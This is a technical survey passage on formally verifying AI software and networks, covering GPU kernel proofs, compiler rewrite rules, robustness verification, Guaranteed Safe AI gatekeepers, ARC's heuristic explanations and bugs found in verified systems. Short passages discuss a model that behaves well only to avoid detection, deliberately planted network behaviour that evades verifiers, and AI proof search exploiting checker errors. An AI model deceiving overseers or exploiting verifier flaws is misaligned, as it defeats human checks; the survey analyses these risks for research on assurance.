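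The opposite approach is to prove that the rounded results are identical. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) does this for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its specifications build on *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which defines neural-network operations in Lean for both exact and rounded numbers. The researchers asked two language models to write kernels for 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five attempts at each. A kernel was accepted only if there was a proof in Lean that it equals the specification and a proof in the verifier VerCors that its threads do not interfere with each other and stay within their memory.

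| Model | Equal to the specification | Safe threads and memory | Both in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Safety proofs often failed because of missing annotations rather than unsafe kernels. For instance, Opus 5's first kernel for a standard matrix multiplication was already safe, and VerCors accepted it once the model added annotations giving the length of each block of memory.

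Some of the equality proofs failed because the kernel really did differ from its specification, in ways that don't arise in exact arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, which count as equal in comparisons. Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned 0 if y was less than 0 and returned y otherwise. Since −0 is not less than 0, the kernel returned −0 for that input, but the specification requires +0. The difference would affect few programs, but it could affect some, because 1 divided by +0 is infinity and 1 divided by −0 is minus infinity. Another attempt returned 0 if y was less than *or equal to* 0. That version matches the specification on every input, but the automatic prover could not prove that it does. The version that passed returned positive numbers and "not a number" unchanged and turned everything else into +0.

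The other example concerns NaN ("not a number"). To find the largest input for a softmax, GPT-5.6 Terra used a standard CUDA function, fmaxf, which ignores NaN. For a row containing 2, NaN and 5, it returns 5, whereas the specification's maximum is NaN. Lean rejected the kernel in all five attempts, and Browne and colleagues count this as a genuine discrepancy. It should rarely matter in a softmax, however, because the row still contains a NaN after the kernel subtracts 5. The sum of the exponentials is then NaN, and so is every output, as in the specification. The difference would matter in a ReLU, where fmaxf(NaN, 0) returns 0 and removes the only sign that something had gone wrong earlier.

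These proofs depend on a translator that converts the CUDA code into a sequential program in Lean and on an automatic solver that settles many of the steps, and neither comes with a proof. Functions such as the exponential are also difficult because the IEEE standard does not require correct rounding for them. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that the kernel and the specification share. The proof of a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), then holds whatever that function does, as long as the kernel and the specification apply it to the same number. This approach also exposed a kernel that used a faster, less accurate exponential. But the result carries over to real hardware only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential routine, which they may not do if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. Nvidia's compiler can also merge a multiplication and an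 addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, so the compiled kernel's results may differ from those of the proved source in the last digits.

Requiring identical rounding also rules out nearly all the kernels a company would want to use. Optimized kernels reorder additions, so they almost never match the reference bit for bit, as Driscoll and colleagues observe. A proof over exact numbers allows any order of addition, but it doesn't rule out a softmax that overflows, as a proof of identical rounding would.

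A bound on the rounding error would avoid both problems. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard result states that, if no number becomes too large or too small for the format,

|computed − exact| ≤ about n × 2<sup>−24</sup> × (|A<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub>| + … + |A<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>|)

For 256 products, the error is at most about 15 millionths of the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Harrison proved similar bounds for functions such as the sine. LARK tests the rounding on a GPU instead of proving such bounds. For a company that already uses LARK, a natural next step would be to prove them for its most important kernels, which would be more useful than proving that outputs match bit for bit.

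### Compiler rewrites and training plans

A compiler for AI programs represents a model as a graph of operations and applies rewrite rules that replace parts of the graph with something faster. A simple rule might remove two consecutive transpositions of a matrix, which cancel out. The XLA compiler applies hundreds of these rules. Its developers check them with tests and restrict some out of caution. For example, one rule merges the zeros that a program adds around an image into the convolution that follows. In a code comment, the developers write that they "cowardly refuse to think about" images that also have zeros between the pixels, so XLA does not apply the rule to them.

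Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, built a tool that proves such rules automatically. The difficulty is that a rule should hold for arrays of any size and with any number of axes (a list has one axis, a matrix has two). Checking small cases is not enough, as one of their examples shows. It compares two procedures:

- Keep the first half of the array along each axis, then set to zero every entry that is not first along any axis.
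- Keep every second entry along each axis, then set the same positions to zero.

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the first procedure keeps 1, 2 and ends with 1, 0. The second keeps 1, 3 and also ends with 1, 0. The two agree on every list because only the first entry is kept from the original list in the final result. They differ on a 4 × 4 matrix with the numbers 1 to 16 in reading order, where the first procedure gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 0) and the second gives (1, 3) and (9, 0). A developer who had proved the rule only for lists would have introduced a silent error for matrices.

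TensorRight avoids this with a general theorem. For each rule it can express, it calculates a maximum number of axes to check. If the rule holds for every number of axes up to that maximum, it holds for any number. An automatic solver then proves these few cases with the sizes left as variables. The tool could express 121 of 175 XLA rules and proved 115 of them, nearly all within a second. The best earlier automatic tool could express 18 and proved 16, and only for fixed sizes. Arora and colleagues also proved a version of the padding rule that covers the case XLA's developers had avoided. But they rewrote the rules in their own notation, so the proofs assume that XLA's code matches the rewritten rules. TensorRight also cannot express operations that depend on how an array is laid out in memory, such as reshaping it.

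Training software needs a similar kind of proof because it splits one model across many GPUs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool for this, TrainVerify, which proves that a parallel plan is mathematically equivalent to the model that the developer specified. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a constant b. A plan might give the first half of W's columns to one GPU and the second half to another, then add their results:

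W<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b = Wx + b

If each GPU adds b before the GPUs combine their results, the sum contains 2b with two GPUs and 8b with eight. The model could still train, only somewhat worse, so the error might go unnoticed. Comparing the formulas reveals the error without running the model.

For a large model, the formulas would be far too long to compare directly. TrainVerify therefore checks the plan stage by stage and replaces the huge matrices with small ones of the same structure. Like TensorRight's shortcut, this one needs justification because two procedures that agree on a small case may differ on a larger one. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* also describes tools that apply known rewrite rules to two graphs until the graphs match or the rules run out. These tools depend on having the right rules.

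A proof of this kind could have exposed the bug in BLOOM's training software, which scaled some gradients on only one GPU, but only if the plan included the scaling step. If the plan had ended at the gradients and left the scaling to ordinary library code, the proof would have succeeded and the copies would still have drifted apart.

### Permission checks in Cedar

Permission checks involve no rounding and few interacting threads, so the proofs are simpler. Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing permission rules. A company writes policies that permit or forbid actions. When a request arrives, Cedar counts the permit policies that match it, P, and the forbid policies that match it, F. The rule is

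allow the request only if P ≥ 1 and F = 0

Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that Cedar refuses any request that matches a forbid policy and any request that no policy permits. These proofs take a line or two once the rule is written as allowing a request only if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. Most of the work is defining exactly when a policy matches. The theorems cover every possible request, including any that an attacker tricks a language model into sending, so nobody has to predict how the language model will behave.

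Software that has been proved to follow its specification can still surprise its users. Cedar's specification requires it to skip any policy whose evaluation causes an error. Suppose a company forbids access to anyone whose record has the field "contractor" set to true, but one contractor's record lacks the field. Looking up the missing field causes an error, so Cedar skips the forbid policy and lets the contractor in if some permit policy matches. To prevent this, Cedar includes a validator that checks policies against a declared list of fields before anyone uses them. Amazon's engineers proved that the policies it accepts cannot cause errors of this kind.

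The Cedar program that companies run is written in Rust, a language suited to fast software, rather than in Lean. To check that it matches the Lean version, the engineers generate random policies and requests, send them to both versions and compare the decisions. If the versions agree on 100 million random requests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 3 in 100 million requests generated the same way. The theorem covers all requests to the Lean version, but the evidence that the Rust version matches it comes from a sample, and an attacker can send requests unlike those in the sample.

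AWS instead translated the proved code into Java for the permission check it spent four years on. This removes the risk that two separately written programs disagree, but the translation must be correct. Cedar's approach lets programmers write and optimize the Rust version as they like. Browne and colleagues suggest Cedar's approach for GPU kernels too, because their translator handles only a limited part of CUDA.

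### Which methods could have caught the top-k error

None of these tools, as it stands, could have caught the error that made Claude's sampler lose its most probable token in 2025.

| Tool | What it takes for granted | Why it would have missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| LARK | Exact arithmetic, unlimited memory, its GPU model, the Lean version of each PyTorch operation | Covers no TPU programs and refuses the bf16 format |
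| Lean with VerCors | The translator from CUDA, the automatic solvers, a shared exponential | Checks source code, and the fault was in the compiler |
| ProofWright | Integer or exact arithmetic, annotations that people check by hand | Handles only kernels with one output per thread |
| VOLTA | Exact arithmetic, a correct reference kernel, its own equality checker | Reads only Nvidia's PTX |
| TensorRight | That XLA applies the rules as written | Covers rewrite rules, not the top-k operation |
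| TrainVerify | That the GPUs carry out the plan and each operation correctly | Covers the training plan, not the sampler |
| Cedar's proofs | That random tests expose any difference between the Lean and Rust versions | Cover only permission rules |

VOLTA's method comes closest because it examines code that a compiler has already produced. Even if it were adapted for TPUs, VOLTA would need all sizes in advance, so Anthropic would have had to repeat the check for every batch size and model configuration in use, which is practical at three minutes a check. The check would also have had to include the neighbouring operations, because they affected whether the error appeared. More seriously, VOLTA cannot handle a program whose next step depends on its data, and many ways of finding the k largest numbers compare two numbers and branch on the result.

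A proof that assumed exact arithmetic could have exposed the fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results that rounding could not explain. Such a proof would have missed the related fault of December 2024, when the compiler kept some probabilities in 32 bits and others in 16. In exact arithmetic the two versions of each probability are equal, so the proof would have succeeded while the sampler went on losing tokens. Finding that fault requires a proof that models both formats and the conversions between them. The proofs by Browne and colleagues cover only 32-bit numbers.

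Even with the right tool, someone would have had to replace the vague specification of approximate top-k with a precise one, such as "always include the largest value".

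## Proving properties of a trained network

A proof that a GPU kernel multiplies matrices correctly shows that the software calculates what the weights define, whether or not the network is any good. Proving that the network's answers are right requires reasoning about the particular weights that training produced. Researchers can now do this for some narrow properties of networks with millions of weights. Nobody can do it for a chatbot's answers in general, mainly because nobody can define precisely which answers are acceptable.

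### Properties that someone can state

The most common property is local robustness. Take a photograph that a network classifies as a stop sign, and let every pixel value change by up to a small amount ε. The network is robust at that photograph if no such change alters its answer. The network picks the class with the highest score, so a verifier (a tool that searches for such proofs) has to show that for every permitted image x and every other class i,

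score<sub>stop</sub>(x) − score<sub>i</sub>(x) > 0

This condition compares the network's outputs only with each other. If the network had mistaken the stop sign for a speed limit, a similar proof would show that it makes the mistake reliably. The proof also covers only small changes to one photograph, and a car's next photograph of a stop sign will almost certainly differ by more than that.

Some networks have more useful specifications. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a network that estimates how many records a database query will match. A larger input must never lead to a smaller estimate. Another network, from Collins Aerospace, predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part. Its prediction must stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

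### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

The simplest way to prove such a property is to work out the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x), h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −x), y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

Both neurons are ReLUs. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires y to stay below 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the network meets the specification.

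Interval arithmetic fails to prove the property. Both h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x.

These losses multiply in deeper networks. Suppose one layer calculates the sum and the difference of two numbers, and the next layer does the same with the results. The two layers together double the original numbers, so numbers that started between 0 and 1 end between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 3, a range twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide, and hardly any useful property follows from it.

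Better tools keep formulas instead of ranges. Between x = −1 and x = 1, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the property is proved. In deeper networks this still leaves gaps, because each line only approximates a bent function.

Exact methods close the gaps by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h<sub>1</sub> is x, h<sub>2</sub> is 0, and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, the neurons swap roles and y again lies between 0 and 1. The network is linear within each case, so the bounds are exact. But every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each, so splitting on every neuron could produce 2<sup>300</sup>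 cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers therefore split only where they must and drop a case as soon as a quickly computed bound settles it.

No refinement is likely to remove the exponential worst case. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a huge family of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A single neuron can check one statement in such a puzzle. Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. The statement "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 in exactly that case. A network with one such neuron for each statement can count the failures, and the count can be 0 exactly when the statements can all be true together.

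The worst case doesn't always occur in practice. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verification tools, gives all tools the same networks, properties and time limits. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight reported for 2025 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%.

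A tool solves a task by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The winner found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so the 94% measures how many tasks the tool solved, not how safe the networks are. Nearly a third of the tasks involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and without those tasks the share solved falls to 91%.

| Network | Weights | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
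|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

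The ACAS Xu row shows how much the tools have improved. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only one pixel, so little can vary in most of that very large network. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. Transformers, including today's language models, contain more kinds of curved functions than networks built from ReLUs.

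Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the task designers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would rarely be caught. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

This is a weakness of the whole field. Lean checks LARK's kernel proofs, but most network verifiers only report that they have found a proof. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They include some tasks with well-hidden counterexamples to test for false proofs, and they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

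Checkable proofs will matter more as developers use AI to write verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was created in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 tasks, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results for it, compared with one for α,β-CROWN.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value, classified 57% of a standard set of test images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. Even then, the network gave a correct answer that α,β-CROWN could prove robust for only 35% of the images.

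### When the deployed network rounds differently

Most verifiers reason about a network using exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. In the earlier example with three significant digits, the exact sum is 1276.8, so a proof that it exceeds 1275 is correct. But with rounding, one order of addition gives 1270, so the property fails when the computer runs the calculation.

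In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found cases in which floating-point error made two verifiers unsound, meaning they could certify a property that did not hold.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them and the settings it uses. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a GPU processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same GPU processed them singly. The team tried ten verifier set-ups on five such networks. Every set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of them, including one whose behaviour depended on the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

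Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary networks change this much with batch size. The result matters most to a company that downloads weights from a stranger and relies on a certificate that they are robust. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help that company, because its computers would still round the numbers when running the network.

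One remedy is to fix the order of additions and the number format, then calculate the bounds in the same order. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is reliable under those conditions. But fixing the order can slow a model down, as Thinking Machines found. Where the order can vary, a verifier could instead widen each range by a rounding bound that holds for any order, like the one for sums of products in GPU kernels. The wider ranges would make some true properties impossible to prove.

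VNN-COMP allows for rounding error when it judges counterexamples. A tool gets full points for an input that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that input doesn't overrule another tool's proof that the property holds. Two verifiers can therefore give opposite answers and both receive points.

### From pixels to sentences

One of the sentence classifiers in the competition recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted all the versions into numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

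The proof covers only the box, which approximates the possible wordings of the question. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. These gaps come from the specification, so a faster verifier would not close them.

Verification also becomes harder as models grow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a check on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The check tests whether the most probable next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text shift slightly. For shifts of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

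Even those certificates are not strict proofs, because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers adjusted by experiment. The researchers certified 54% of the samples with a factor of 1.5, then raised it to 2 to eliminate unsound results. With the higher factor, they found no unsound results in 150 different samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

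A strict proof about a much larger model would still leave open the main question of whether its answers are harmless. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. The same answer can help one person protect their family and another person harm theirs. No formula over the words of the answer can separate the two cases, because the harm depends on what people do afterwards. A proof that an answer is harmless would need to include some description of the world outside the computer.

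### The proposal to prove safety against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a way to supply that description. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to this standard.

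Suppose an AI plans the output of power stations. The world model would describe how demand, weather and transmission lines behave, including the uncertainty about each. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million per day. The AI would submit each plan with a proof that it meets the specification, and a program called a gatekeeper would block any plan whose proof failed. Nobody would need to understand the AI's weights, because the proof is about the plan, not the network that produced it.

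In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that such models do not exist for most of the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of written rules, and even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks the models that some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

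Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the proposal does not promise a failure rate of zero. The specification can limit the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty. This reply corrects a misreading but answers only part of the objection, because a probability calculated from a model is reliable only if the model includes everything important. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters. The chance of disaster could then be as high as 1%, and proving a lower limit within the model would hardly reduce it.

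Someone who co-wrote *Provably Safe AI* commented on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepting most of Dickson's specific points but drawing a different conclusion. The commenter argued that people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics. The prediction about mathematics has held up well, and tools like LARK already depend on that progress. But Dickson's main objection is that we lack knowledge of the world, which AI systems cannot supply by proof alone, however good they become at mathematics.

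Human psychology is the hardest case. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach for AI systems so capable that people may not be able to interact with them safely, because the systems could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone could model psychology completely, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks whose results can be proved. That seems the right question, since the approach might be sound for power grids and still cover little of what people want from AI.

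Another objection in the same discussion is that monitoring an AI while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on a model of the world, and monitoring can reveal that the world no longer behaves as the model predicts. But monitoring helps only if it reveals the discrepancy before the damage is done.

### Where the programme stands

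Dalrymple tested these ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser and Nora Ammann directs the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

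In May 2026 Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from the cancelled work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control. There is a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified software running on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

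The new focus is close to the part of the proposal that critics already accepted. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. ARIA did not cite the objections as its reason for the change, and it still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. But the programme has not yet shown that anyone can prove a general-purpose AI safe relative to a model of the world.

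### Compact proofs and heuristic explanations

Other researchers look for guarantees using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its answers. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a lower limit on the share of lists that a network gets right.

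The obvious way to prove a property is to test the network on every possible list. If each list contains four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, lists. For lists of ten, there are more than 10<sup>18</sup>. Understanding the network can reduce the number of checks. If a proof could establish that only the largest number and one other number matter at a time, only 64<sup>2</sup>, or 4,096, pairs would need checking, whatever the length of the list.

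*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case limit on the network's performance. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, only a weak or useless one. The limit can also be used to grade explanations, since more faithful ones give tighter limits. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

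Their main obstacle resembles the problem with interval arithmetic. An explanation never accounts for the weights exactly, and a proof has to assume that every unexplained remainder has the worst possible effect. If 100 remainders can each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction, the proof has to allow for all of them changing it in the same direction, by a total of 1. In a deep network, the errors also grow as they pass from layer to layer. The networks in the study had a single layer and lacked some of the standard parts of a language model.

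Gross and colleagues suggest no longer assuming the worst case. If the 100 remainders are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues this idea under the name "heuristic explanations". Such an explanation treats whatever is left unexplained as random, so new information could overturn its estimate, whereas a proof remains valid whatever anyone later learns about the network.

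Since 2025 ARC has focused on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Its main successes so far have been with networks that have random weights, and it has opened a public contest to improve its methods for them. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet.

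The assumption of randomness is riskiest where safety matters most. If a model behaved well only to avoid detection, its errors would be coordinated, and adding them up as independent noise would hide the danger. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related difficulty. A heuristic explanation has limited room, and it would have to use some of it to describe a hidden scheme that contributes nothing to the model's performance, while leaving out countless other details that also contribute nothing. An ARC researcher commented there in 2026 that the centre had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier. Those answers can't be tested on random networks, which have learned nothing and so contain no hidden scheme.

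## Deciding how far to trust the system in use

Even a careful company will deploy an AI system with proofs for a few components and only test results for the rest. Several groups have searched formally verified software for bugs, and their findings are the best guide to how far to trust those proofs.

### Bugs in proved software

In 2011 researchers published tests of eleven C compilers. They used a tool to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The tests exposed more than 325 bugs. According to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), eleven of them were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of its main stages.

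One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to an expression that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the program compiled by CompCert evaluated it as false. The mistake was in the part of the front end that interprets the source code, which the proof didn't cover. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and about six processor-years of testing then found no wrong results from the new version.

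Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the bugs found in CompCert. None were in the proved parts. Most were in the last step, an unproved program that writes out the final machine instructions, and they had ordinary causes, such as operands in the wrong order. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing that step systematically, and they think academics pay too much attention to removing assumptions that have never caused a bug.

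Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system of this kind keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The search took more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, or in what that code relied on. Verdi, for example, erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.
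- Three were in the verification tools. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the program that ran it reported success, even for code containing a statement that was plainly false.
- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded.

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. A year of bug reports for four unproved systems included 12 protocol mistakes. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the pattern is the same as CompCert's. One of the eleven connection bugs involved code generated from a proof. A server ran out of memory for nested function calls when it had to send another server more than 500,000 missed requests. The proof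 had not ruled this out because it did not cover memory use.

The connecting code is usually only a few hundred lines long, so a team can test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only what the proofs leave out, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its methods disables parts of a working program and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably omits something.

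More recently, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack it with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it crashed the program through an unproved part that reads archive files. It also found an error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold.

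In July 2026 an error turned up in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it only because of the error. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this error but had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

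Monniaux and Boulmé thought it unlikely that anyone would stumble on an error in a proof checker and believe a false theorem as a result. That still seems right for people, but it is less reassuring for language models that rewrite a proof until the checker accepts it, because this search could also find the checker's errors. A company that relies on AI-written proofs should run them through at least two checkers and keep the checkers up to date.

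### A checksum for matrix products

A proof that a design is correct does not cover a damaged chip, so operators also need checks that run alongside the system. Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of an AI model's computing time, can be checked with unusually little computation.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check it, add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by those two numbers:

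1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The rows of C should add up to 41 and 93, and they do, since 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. If a faulty chip produced 58 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 101, which is 8 too many.

A second checksum, which counts the first column once and the second column twice, can locate the error. For the second row, A and B give 143, but the faulty product gives 43 + 2 × 58 = 159, which is 16 too many. Dividing 16 by 8, the first checksum's discrepancy, gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 8 from 58 corrects it. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) explain in *V-ABFT* that this repair avoids repeating the multiplication but works only if each row has at most one error.

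Errors of +8 and −8 in the same row would cancel in the first checksum. Freivalds' test, an older method, gives each column a random weight of 0 or 1 so that such errors don't always cancel. Of the four possible pairs of weights for the two columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal the errors and the other two don't. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product of any size passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a million.

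For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the simple checksum about 67 million, or 0.05% as many. The slowdown in real implementations is larger. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average of 8.89% for a GPU version, and Gao and colleagues report 11.98% on Ascend AI chips. This is probably because rereading the numbers and disturbing a finely tuned kernel take more time than the extra arithmetic.

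Rounding causes a harder problem because the two ways of calculating a row sum rarely agree exactly, even on a sound chip, so the check has to allow some difference. The usual formula for this tolerance multiplies the number of products in each sum by the format's rounding error, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bf16.

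Khosla (2026) therefore set the tolerance by experiment in *Calibrating the Checksum*. He ran 20,000 bf16 multiplications on one GPU, recorded how far the sums normally differed, and extrapolated to a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. A model that performs 1,000 multiplications for each token would then raise a false alarm about every 1,000 tokens. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only leads to repeating one multiplication.

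Khosla then flipped bits in finished products to see what the check would catch. It detected 304 of 400 single flips in the bits that set a number's scale, or 76%, short of the 90% target he had set beforehand. It detected none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest digit bits, which can change a number by up to 3%. The missed changes of scale are more worrying than the missed digit flips, which probably matter little in training, since Altenbernd and Wiesner found that flipped digit bits had no noticeable effect on the loss.

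Checking earlier is part of the remedy. The chip usually adds up the products in 32 bits and rounds the total to 16 bits only at the end. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before that final rounding can use a tolerance about 1,000 times finer, but adding that check means rewriting the kernel.

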